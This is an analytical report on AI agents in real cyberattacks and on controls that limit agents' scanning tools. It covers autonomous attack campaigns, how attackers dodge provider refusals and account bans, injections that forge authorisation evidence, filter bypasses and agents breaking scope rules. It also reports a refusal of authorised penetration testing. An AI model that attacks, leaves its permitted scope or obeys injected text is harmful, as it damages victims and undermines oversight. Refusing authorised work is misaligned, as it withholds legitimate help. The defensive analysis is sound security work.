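Another open-source platform, CyberStrikeAI, was running on the same server. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* identified it from a banner on one of the server's ports and cites traffic records that showed the server contacting FortiGate devices. The Hacker News (2026) concludes that the attacker used CyberStrikeAI to carry out the attacks. That is plausible, but a banner can't show which of the server's programs made a particular connection.

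### An agent that exposed its operator

The clearest record of an attacker using an agent comes from Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks. A Chinese-speaking attacker ran DeepSeek in the open-source framework Hermes Agent and sent it instructions through Telegram. An MCP server let the agent search FOFA for exposed machines and prepare Nuclei scans.

The researchers recovered the log of a session on 7 May 2026 and found no instructions from the operator after the initial task. The agent first looked for installations of Langflow, a program for building AI applications, that had a known flaw. It found 84 installations, one of which ran a version with the flaw. The attack failed because it required a setting that was turned off on the target.

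The agent then decided that Langflow wasn't worth more effort. It compared how widely ten families of software were installed and read through public exploit code. It chose n8n, a program for automating office work, partly because 258 people had bookmarked the n8n exploit on GitHub. FOFA listed 25,209 installations of n8n in China, from which the agent sampled about 100 addresses and probed roughly 40. Three ran vulnerable versions. The exploit also needed a web form that accepted files without a login, and the agent couldn't find one on those three or on more than 50 other machines.

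Unit 42 calls this a functional "end-to-end autonomous offensive capability", which overstates the result because the last step never worked. The researchers argue that the attack came close, since targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. That is true, but requiring a login is an ordinary precaution. They also estimate that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting work in minutes. We doubt this, because someone with a simple script could check the versions of 40 machines in an afternoon.

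The same attacker had more success working by hand. They took data from three organisations through a Citrix flaw and ran commands on 11 servers running the programming tool Marimo. Unit 42 classes these attacks as manual, although the attacker appears to have used OpenAI's coding agent Codex in the folders where they developed exploits. The Codex conversations were gone, so nobody can tell how much Codex contributed.

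Unit 42 could see all this because the agent, responding to a Telegram command, mistakenly started a file server in the operator's home directory instead of an isolated folder. Anyone who connected could read the operator's API keys, exploit scripts, target lists and session logs. The operator had otherwise been fairly careful, emptying exploit folders after use.

### ARTEX and agents that did break in

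By the autumn of 2026, attackers' agents were breaking into systems with little human help. Many of these agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing framework that a developer called Autumn-27 released in July. An operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective. ARTEX then divides the objective into tasks for several agents, which use existing security tools (Shivam, 2026, *ARTEX explained*). It has no model of its own, so the operator chooses one.

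Check Point Research also investigated ARTEX, with much better evidence than it had for HexStrike AI. According to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026), the researchers found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX. Ten of them exposed their full databases, including the operators' instructions. In one campaign against cryptocurrency targets, the operator set 292 objectives and gave no further prompts. The agents produced 230 findings and 400,791 messages, or about 1,370 messages per objective.

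Agents on these systems exploited real flaws, obtained cloud credentials and, in one case, independently carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through a company they rely on. Yet the cryptocurrency campaign earned its operator nothing, and the agents sometimes mistook a successful reply from a website's API for proof that they had stolen money.

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned about ARTEX on 13 November, reporting that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) lists the main attacks and separates attempts from confirmed harm.

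| Attackers | Targets | Confirmed result |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, in an attack through the software company ConnectWise | More than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 environments | At least 162 compromised |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations | At least nine compromised |
| A Chinese-speaking attacker | Three South Korean banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
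| A South Korean gang | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen |

Reports of attacks can confuse attempts with break-ins. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the ConnectWise attack "enabled access to" more than 2,250 customers. The FBI's statement, quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), refers only to attempted logins. The 162 confirmed cases are about 7% of the 2,250 customers.

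The table also doesn't show how much of each attack the agents carried out. The attacker who targeted the banks combined ARTEX with Claude Code, and the South Korean gang used ARTEX for most, but not all, of its attacks.

Much of what is known about these agents comes from attackers who left their servers open. Amazon's investigators, Unit 42 and Check Point Research all relied on such mistakes. Attackers who secure their servers are probably more skilled on average, so a competent attacker may be able to do more with an agent than the known cases suggest.

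### How much the tool layer matters

A controlled experiment can show what would have happened without the agent's tools, which real attacks can't. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment on 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines each. Claude Sonnet 4 attacked every network both by writing its own commands and by using a tool layer, also called Incalmo. The tool layer let the model choose a broad task, such as scanning part of the network, while conventional software handled the details.

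The model had five attempts at each network, each limited to 75 minutes. The researchers counted a network as a success if any attempt reached a critical asset, meaning an important machine or set of data.

| Outcome | Own commands | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Success in at least one attempt | 3 of 40 networks | 37 of 40 |
| Success in all five attempts | 0 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Every critical asset obtained over the five attempts | 0 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

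The tool layer mattered more than model size. On a subset of ten networks, small models with Incalmo succeeded on nine, while larger models without it succeeded on two. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

Singer and colleagues also tested Incalmo with its broad tasks replaced by 19 narrower actions, and none of the ten models they tried succeeded on any of the ten networks. The number of tools an agent has is therefore a poor guide to its abilities. HexStrike AI's 150 tools may add less to an agent's abilities than a few tools that reliably handle a whole stage of an attack.

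Incalmo's software already contained exploits for known flaws, so the model mainly had to choose what to try. In a separate test on three networks, an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, failed on all three when it had to carry out every task as well as plan the attack, but it could succeed on all of them when it carried out only some of the tasks.

The networks had no defenders, and all the flaws were publicly known. Anthropic, which took part in the research, adds that the team built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, so attacking real networks would require new ones. Incalmo failed on three networks, all of which had to be scanned from both outside and inside. The model didn't seem to account for the fact that a scan's results depend on where it starts.

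Newer models rely less on such help. In a later comparison by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used only standard tools to attack a simulation of the 2017 break-in at the credit agency Equifax and succeeded in two of five attempts. It still made no meaningful progress without Incalmo on five of nine simulated networks. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic's warning that prompt patching is more urgent because the real attackers had also used a published flaw that Equifax hadn't patched.

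Attackers can also get further by buying more computing power, even without a better tool layer. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power a model used during the attack, so each doubling produced roughly the same gain, and the researchers saw no plateau.

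Sonnet 4.5 is now more than a year old, and we expect the strongest current models to need a specialised tool layer even less. The layer probably still matters a great deal for the small, cheap models that an attacker can run without a provider.

### The case for publishing scanning agents

The people who publish these programs argue that defenders need them. HexStrike AI's creator, Muhammad Osama, told Cybernews that he built it to give defenders the speed that attackers were starting to gain. Singer and colleagues released Incalmo's code and argue that earlier dual-use security tools have helped defenders more than attackers.

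The best evidence that defenders benefit comes from a test on a real university network with about 8,000 machines. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2026) evaluated ten professional testers alongside six existing agents and a new one called ARTEMIS. ARTEMIS's findings were comparable in quality to those of the strongest professionals. Lin and colleagues report that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. According to Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, ARTEMIS also kept finding vulnerabilities after 8.5 hours, when everyone else had stopped.

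ARTEMIS reported more false positives than the professionals and struggled with graphical programs. Most of the existing agents did worse than most of the professionals, so a company that downloads an ordinary agent shouldn't expect the same results as ARTEMIS.

Attackers get the same savings and can often use them more easily. A false positive takes up a company engineer's time, but an attacker with thousands of possible victims can move on to the next one. Defenders also have to repair whatever the agent finds. The FBI considers ARTEX especially good at finding flaws in neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. These flaws often take the longest to fix because nobody is clearly responsible for the systems.

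The FBI also warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex attacks. With AI, the FortiGate attacker, who had modest skills, produced as much as a larger team but didn't get past well-defended systems. Organisations with weak security may therefore suffer most from cheap agents, and are also the least likely to run such agents on their own networks.

Whether publishing these tools does more good than harm depends mostly on how quickly defenders use them and fix what they find, which nobody has measured. But a developer can't undo publication. Autumn-27 removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October after reports of attacks, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition are still available.

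We think developers should publish the parts that scan and report more readily than the parts that carry out attacks, because Incalmo's results suggest that the attack parts help weak models most. Holding those parts back would hinder defenders, who sometimes need to exploit a flaw to prove that it isn't a false positive. A developer could offer the attack tools separately to customers who show they have permission to test a system.

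### Refusals, bans and restricted access

Model providers can refuse harmful requests, which hinders some attackers. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests from an account it linked to the DeepSeek campaign. OpenAI had disabled that account before Unit 42 shared its findings. OpenAI's safeguards also prevented Singer and colleagues from testing several of its models with Incalmo.

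But refusals also block legitimate work. Claude Code immediately refused to take part in the authorised university test. Attackers can exploit the difficulty of telling authorised work from attacks by pretending to be security professionals. Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers using such false identities to get Gemini's help with vulnerability research. Attackers also used Claude in the FortiGate campaign and the attacks on South Korean banks, so its safeguards didn't stop every misuse.

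Banning an account is less effective against an attacker who has many. Google's researchers describe attackers who automate the registration of new accounts, or who use relay software to combine many accounts from several providers. Losing one account barely interrupts these attacks, and the relay makes it harder to see which requests come from the same attacker. The researchers suggest that providers look for the network infrastructure these relays use, which could expose a group of accounts at once.

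Providers also limit access to some of their most capable cyber models, for example through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Checking a customer in advance gives a provider more information than a single prompt does. These checks don't stop an attacker who steals an approved customer's login, and they may be harder for small companies and independent researchers to pass.

All three measures work only if the attacker uses a provider that applies them. In the ten exposed ARTEX databases, Check Point Research saw safeguards take effect only with Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and the operator responded by switching to more permissive Chinese models. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice, which the FBI attributes to their capabilities, low cost and lack of visible safeguards when the user presents the task as penetration testing.

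Attackers can also run open models on their own computers, where no company can refuse their requests or close their accounts. In *Let it hack* (2026), researchers ran open models this way and gave them scanning and exploitation tasks on a standard set of vulnerable test machines. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen carried out several real exploits without human help.

None of these studies measured how much capability attackers lose when they switch to a permissive model. The ARTEX attacks suggest that attackers keep enough capability to break into poorly protected systems, so provider safeguards probably matter most for attacks that only the strongest models can carry out. Anthropic considers building AI for defenders more scalable than relying on catching attackers.

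The logistics company can protect itself without knowing which model an attacker uses. It can take its firewalls' management pages off the public internet and require a second factor to log in, which would have stopped the password attacks on FortiGate devices. ARTEX's heavy traffic can also set off alarms, but they are of little use if an intrusion takes less than three hours and nobody checks them until Monday. The company should let its software slow down or block a burst of automated requests before an engineer reviews it.

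## Limiting which scans an agent can see and run

An operator can limit an agent's scans by withholding a tool's entry from the model, refusing a call the model has written, or accepting the call but restricting its arguments. The table applies these three controls to our invented logistics company.

| Control | At the logistics company | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | The host leaves the intrusive scan out of the model's input | Anyone who knows the tool's name may still be able to call it |
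| Refusing | The scanning server rejects an intrusive scan that the machine's owner hasn't approved | The model still sees the tool and may keep trying |
| Restricting arguments | The wrapper accepts only approved machines and fixes every other option | Permitted scans requested for a bad reason |

A privilege label in a tool's description, like those Parkinson and colleagues tested, is weaker than any of these because it only influences the model's choice.

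A list of permitted tools can't replace limits on arguments. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the server-management system Kubernetes, gives the example of a tool that sets how many copies of an application run. Calling it is usually routine, but setting the number to zero shuts the application down. Similarly, a scan of the invoicing machine and a scan of a supplier's machine differ only in one argument, the target.

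### Why the server must also refuse hidden tools

Hiding a tool from a model works better than telling the model not to use it. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) gave three models 200 requests designed to get them to use a tool outside their role. In one request, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer asks an analytics assistant for an urgent refund. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

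| Model | No restriction | Prompt lists the permitted tools | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design. The other figures probably overstate the problem, because Uppala required the models to call a tool. In a further test, the models could decline. When the permitted tools couldn't satisfy a request, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool 99% of the time, whether or not the other tools were hidden. Qwen called no tool for 35% of these requests with the instruction and 86% with the other tools hidden. On permitted work, hiding the other tools lowered Qwen's success rate from 60.7% with the instruction to 48.6%, but raised Llama's from 77.9% to 82.1%.

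Hiding a tool from the model doesn't stop the server from running it. mcp-server-kubernetes offered three settings for restricting what agents could do. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), versions before 3.6.0 applied these settings when listing tools ("tools/list") but not when running them ("tools/call"), so any client that knew a tool's name could call it. Anyone can read the names in the public source code. CIRCL's *GHSA-cr22-wjx7-2w6m* describes a test in which a deletion tool was missing from the list in all three restricted modes and still ran when called directly. Requiring a login didn't prevent this, because the server checked who could connect but not which tools they could use.

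Filters can also fail because they run too early or check too little of a command. GitLab's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026) explains that OpenClaw applied the operator's policy to its tool list before adding tools from bundled servers, so the policy never checked those tools. GitLab also describes a different Kubernetes server that tried to block changes by inspecting only the first word of a command, so a harmful command could get through if it followed a harmless one.

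Uppala's software avoids the first of these mistakes by applying the same rules to every call as to the list. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) adds that trusting a server shouldn't mean trusting all its tools. In its design, the host keeps a closed list of permitted tools for each server, so any tool the server adds later is unavailable until someone approves it.

### How Risk-Aware Causal Gating chooses what to show

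A fixed list of tools doesn't suit an assistant that occasionally needs a powerful one. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, June 2026) proposes Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), which decides before every step which tools the model sees.

RACG relies on a contract for each tool. Besides a description and an optional cost, the contract contains:

- preconditions, the facts that must be known before the tool can run
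- effects, the facts that the tool produces
- a risk level of low, medium or high
- authorisation evidence, the facts that must be established before a medium- or high-risk tool may appear.

The logistics company could write these contracts for its four tools.

| Tool | Preconditions | Effects | Risk | Authorisation evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory lookup | Name of the system | Machine's identifier and owner, and its approval for ordinary scans if it has one | Low | None |
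| Ordinary scan | Machine's identifier | Scan result | Medium | Approval for ordinary scans |
| Intrusive scan | Machine's identifier | Scan result | High | Owner's consent to an intrusive scan |
| Ticket | Scan result | Open ticket | Medium | Owner's name from the inventory |

Iyer and Babu assign a low level to tools that only read, a medium level to changes that are reversible or have limited effects, and a high level to actions that are irreversible, are visible to outsiders or transfer something of value. The lookup is clearly low. Opening a ticket is medium because another team sees it but can close it. The intrusive scan is high because it can lock accounts and expose working passwords, which nobody can undo.

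We rated the ordinary scan medium, although it is harder to classify and Iyer and Babu advise choosing the higher level in doubtful cases. The scan is limited to approved company machines, and the worst likely result is a crashed service that someone has to restart. A scan of an outside firm's machine would certainly be high.

Before each step, RACG does the following:

1. If the known facts already include the goal, it shows no tools.
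2. Otherwise, it searches for sequences of tools that lead from the known facts to the goal and picks the one with the lowest score.
3. It takes the first tool in that sequence.
4. It shows this tool if the risk is low or the authorisation evidence is present.
5. If the evidence is missing, it shows the lowest-risk trusted tool that can establish it. If there is none, it shows no risky tool and asks for human help.

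The score adds up the cost and risk of every tool in the sequence:

score = Σ cost + λ × Σ risk

Each tool has a weight of 1 in the experiments. Risk is scored as 0 for low, 1 for medium and 4 for high, so one high-risk step outweighs two medium ones. The operator sets λ, which defaults to 2 and determines how long a detour is worth taking to avoid risk.

Suppose the goal is to open a ticket about the invoicing system. Looking up the machine, running the ordinary scan and opening the ticket scores 3 + 2 × (0 + 1 + 1) = 7. The same sequence with the intrusive scan scores 3 + 2 × (0 + 4 + 1) = 13, so RACG chooses the ordinary scan. If λ were 0, both sequences would score 3.

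### The assistant's exposure before and after approval

Iyer and Babu use three measures of the tools a model can see at a given step. The attack-surface count is the number of visible tools with medium or high risk. The weighted attack surface is the sum of the risk values (0, 1 or 4) of all visible tools. Unauthorised exposure is the number of visible medium- and high-risk tools that lack authorisation evidence.

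When the accountant makes the request, the assistant has only the system's name. The lookup then returns the system's owner and a record that ordinary scans are approved, but no consent to an intrusive scan.

| Measure | All four tools, before approval | RACG, before approval | All four tools, after approval | RACG, after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-surface count | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Weighted attack surface | 0 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
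| Unauthorised exposure | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When all four tools are visible, approval changes only the unauthorised exposure, because the other two measures don't depend on authorisation. After approval, only the intrusive scan is still exposed without authorisation. RACG shows the lookup before approval and the ordinary scan afterwards.

If we labelled the ordinary scan as high, the weighted attack surface would be 9 with all tools visible and 4 with RACG after approval. More importantly, both kinds of scan would score the same, so RACG would have no basis for choosing the ordinary one. Choosing the higher label when in doubt is therefore not always safer.

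None of these measures covers the arguments passed to a scan, so an attack-surface count of 1 can mean a scan that works on one machine or on ten thousand.

### Results, over-blocking and forged evidence

Iyer and Babu tested RACG on RiskGate, their own benchmark of 182 tasks and 100 simulated tools for calendars, email and files, with no scanners. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looks useful before anyone has authorised it. The first agent they tested was a simple program that follows every injected instruction if the tool it needs is visible, which is the worst case for any filter.

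| Tools shown | Attack-surface count | Weighted attack surface | Unauthorised exposures per task | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26.00 | 95.00 | 76.16 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 7.77 | 5.51 | 100% |
| Every tool whose preconditions are met | 1.51 | 4.74 | 3.11 | 75% |
| The next necessary tool, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 25% |
| RACG | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0% |

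The agent completed every task with each of these filters. A filter can look safe by blocking too much, so Iyer and Babu also measured over-blocking. With RACG, the tool the agent needed next was visible at 94% of steps, and no task that required authorisation failed because RACG withheld a tool.

That depends on λ. At λ = 0.5, half of the tasks that required authorisation failed. The penalty was too small to make a longer, authorised route worthwhile, so RACG kept selecting a shortcut through a risky tool and then hiding that tool.

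The researchers then let seven hosted models choose the tools: three Claude models, three Amazon Nova models and GPT-OSS 120B. Each model faced 240 injection attempts per filter. With the filter that ignores risk, every model made the harmful call in 25% of attempts. With RACG, no model made the harmful call, and all seven completed every task that required authorisation.

The seven identical results are weak evidence about the models. The 25% comes from 20 of the 80 tasks, which Iyer and Babu built with a risky shortcut. On those tasks, the simpler filter shows the risky tool too early, and it usually shows only one tool at a time. The researchers also required the models to choose a tool wherever the service allowed this. A model then has almost no way to avoid the harmful call, so the test mainly confirms that the two filters work as designed.

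RACG fails if untrusted text can create authorisation evidence. When Iyer and Babu let injections write evidence directly into the list of known facts, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 25%, the same as with the simpler filter. They therefore require evidence to come only from trusted sources, such as a user's confirmation or a system check. A banner claiming the owner has consented to an intrusive scan must never count as consent.

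The inventory needs the same care because many companies fill theirs partly from automatic scans, which lets a compromised machine influence its own entry. The approval should be in a separate field that only the IT department can edit.

RACG also assumes that the model can't call a tool it hasn't been shown, but mcp-server-kubernetes allowed such calls. MCP doesn't let a server change its tool list as a side effect of earlier requests, so the host has to hide tools step by step, and the scanning server has to check the approval itself when a call arrives. Even then, RACG doesn't prevent harmful arguments, misuse of a tool after authorisation or the effects of a wrong risk label.

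### Filtering by necessity alone

RACG builds on Causal Minimal Tool Filtering (CMTF), the simpler filter in those tests. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) presents CMTF as a way to make agents more reliable and cheaper to run. CMTF finds the shortest sequence of tools that leads from the known facts to the goal, and shows the agent only the next tool. It does not use evidence of authorisation, and in the main experiments it did not account for risk.

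*ToolMenuBench* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) is a benchmark for comparing filters. Babu and Iyer ran six filters on seven models with 25, 100 or 250 tools, and added distractors such as near-duplicates and tools that are useful only later. The full experiment had 26,460 runs. The table compares each paper's main filter with showing every tool.

| Experiment | Filter | Completed tasks | Tokens per task |
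|---|---|---|---|
| *ToolChoiceConfusion*, four models | CMTF | 83% → 99% | 24,569 → 2,405 |
| ToolMenuBench, seven models | CMTF | 32.1% → 85.7% | 56,062 → 1,125 |
| RiskGate, simple program | RACG | 100% → 100% | 29,875 → 1,350 (estimated) |

Across the seven hosted models, RACG used an average of 2,456 tokens per task, compared with 2,101 for CMTF, because it sometimes adds a step to establish authorisation. Tokens are the word fragments that models process, and providers usually charge by the token, so RACG costs slightly more.

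A short list of tools isn't enough by itself. In ToolMenuBench, showing only the five best keyword matches led to 22.1% success, less than showing every tool. CMTF's results varied from 62.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100% for three other models, even though it showed each model about one tool at a time.

The figures also depend heavily on the design of each test. One of the other filters shows every tool on a path to the goal, including tools for later steps. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, it showed an average of 1.9 tools per step and reached 99% success. In ToolMenuBench, it showed an average of 26 and reached 24%, so the two papers probably implemented it differently.

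The same two researchers wrote all three papers, as well as the benchmarks and the contracts. The contracts specify what each tool will produce, and the simulated tools produce exactly that, so CMTF and RACG work with something close to an answer key. A real scan can time out or return a version number that nobody can interpret. The contract would still list a scan result, and the filter might show the ticket tool anyway. Penetration testing would be even harder to describe in advance, because the tester often doesn't know the next step until the previous scan has finished.

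The logistics company has only four tools, so it doesn't need CMTF or RACG. It could get most of the benefit from one rule that hides the intrusive scan unless the approval record contains the owner's consent. CMTF and RACG make more sense for a system like HexStrike AI, which has 150 tools, although someone would have to write and maintain a contract for each one.

### Checking where a scan will really go

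Hiding scans from an agent does not limit which machines it can target, and instructions in the prompt are an unreliable way to set that limit. *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark for penetration-testing agents, uses the agents' instructions to ban destructive and out-of-scope actions. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) tested how well such instructions work by giving eight models 30 security tasks that could be completed only by breaking a stated rule. Each model stayed within scope in between 34.4% and 86.7% of its runs, and wording the rules casually or formally made no significant difference. The rates would be higher in ordinary work, where there is usually a permitted way to finish the task, but they are still too low for a company to rely on.

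The scanning server should therefore keep its own list of permitted targets. A name can pass the check and still lead somewhere else, so the server has to check the address that it will actually contact. Three MCP programs got this wrong:

- mcp-searxng checked the text of a web address but never looked up where the name led. A harmless-looking name could point to an internal machine, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53791 · Npm · Mcp-Searxng* (2026).
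- auth-fetch-mcp blocked the server's own address but missed an alternative way of writing it, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49857* (2026) explains.
- An MCP gateway looked up the name during the check and again when connecting. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3684* points out that an attacker who controls the name's records can change the answer in between.

All three programs tried to block forbidden addresses. A list of permitted addresses handles unusual spellings better, because the server rejects any address that doesn't match the list. The server must then connect to the address it has checked, without looking up the name again.

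Every redirect needs a new scope check. In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) give the example of an agent that may test any subdomain of a client's website. A permitted page redirects the agent to a similar-looking domain outside the client's site. Their monitor allows the first request and blocks the redirected one. For this to work with a scanner, the wrapper has to stop the scanner from following redirects by itself.

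Software can't always settle whether a target is in scope. David and colleagues ask, for example, whether a client's subdomain is still in scope if it runs on another company's servers. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes having a model estimate whether a newly discovered machine is in scope and sending uncertain cases to a person. It seems reasonable to let a model suggest additions to the list of in-scope targets, but it shouldn't make the final decision.

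A target list prevents scans of machines that are off limits, but it doesn't prevent forbidden actions on a permitted machine. In one ScopeBench task, the agent may try to read a restricted helpdesk ticket but may not reassign the ticket to itself, and both requests go to the same server. David and colleagues therefore also limit the kinds of request the agent can make, for example by allowing only those that read data.

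### Intrusive scans and rate limits

The server should disable intrusive scans by default and enable them only with approval, for one machine at a time. This stops an agent from switching to an intrusive scan because the ordinary one failed. It doesn't protect old equipment that an ordinary scan can crash. It also doesn't prevent information disclosure, and neither does the fixed allowlist in NetInjectBench.

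Rate limits reduce the damage from an agent that keeps scanning. With a limit of 20 targets an hour, the Anthropic model that scanned roughly 9,000 targets would have needed almost 19 days. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* suggests separate limits for each agent, tool and session.

A scanner should limit how often each machine is scanned, as well as how many scans each user can request. If 50 employees may each request ten scans a day, one server could receive 500 without anyone exceeding their own limit. The limits should count machines and probes as well as calls, because a single call can cover a whole address range. These limits don't help when one probe is enough to crash a service.

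### Approvals that expire

An approval should end when the reason for it ends. Otherwise the assistant might use a January approval to scan an address in March, when the address belongs to another company. The server should check the expiry time before each scan and stop any scan still running when the approval expires. David and colleagues leave time windows out of their formal rules, so a company that adopts their design would have to add this check. An expiry time doesn't prevent misuse while the approval is valid.

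Before the agent adds a machine or a more intrusive test, a person should approve it, normally the machine's owner. The accountant can't consent on behalf of the finance-systems team. Requiring approval prevents the agent from expanding the scan based on its own broad interpretation of "our systems".

An approval must cover exactly what the person saw. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes coding agents that got approval for a file name and then acted on a different file that the name pointed to. In its proposed design, software looks up what a request will affect before asking for approval. The approval then covers only that request, expires, and works only once. An approval for a scan should likewise name the machine, the address, the scan options and the person who asked for it.

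Commey tested a prototype for coding agents against 74 attacks. A list of permitted tools failed to stop 66 of them, while the prototype failed to stop two and held 14 for a person to review. But it completed only 43 of 46 harmless operations and four of seven longer workflows. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge such controls by the requests they wrongly refuse and the burden they put on users, as well as the attacks they stop. Commey's prototype also can't stop a harmful request if a misleading description persuades the reviewer to approve it.

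### Network isolation and audit records

All these checks fail if the agent can bypass the software that applies them. *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out that a gateway governs only the tools routed through it. If the logistics company's assistant also had a general command-line tool, it could run a scanner directly without contacting the scanning server. *aiAuthZ* prevents this by putting the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway and by keeping all credentials on the gateway.

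The right kind of isolation depends on the traffic. A firewall checks little more than an address and a port, so it may not distinguish downloading a software package from sending out stolen data. *AgentBouncer* (2026) therefore sends an agent's traffic through a proxy that can read the full web request. Such a proxy would suit the machine that runs the assistant, but not the scanner, which has to send many kinds of traffic besides web requests. The company can instead protect the scanning server with firewall rules that allow connections only to machines in scope.

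Such rules prevent a mistake in the wrapper from affecting the rest of the network. They leave the machines in scope exposed, and an agent can still send data out through a permitted connection. Both successful attacks on Commey's design worked this way.

The company should also test the isolation. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes checks that run before an agent starts. They test whether each restriction blocks what it should, whether it can be bypassed with direct addresses or unusual ports, and whether permitted connections still work. Similar checks would probably have revealed the internet access in Anthropic's exercises before any model used it.

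Audit records show what happened when the other controls fail. Commey's software writes a signed record before each action and links it to the previous record, which makes later changes detectable. For a scan, the record should contain who requested it, the machine's name and address, the options, the approval and the server's decision, even if the server refused the scan.

A record can't undo a scan, and it helps only if someone reads it. Irregular found that out-of-scope attacks were hard to spot among the intended ones, so software should flag every refused target so engineers don't have to search for them. The records also list machines and their approved tests, which would be useful to an intruder, so the company should restrict access to the records and filter them as carefully as scan results.
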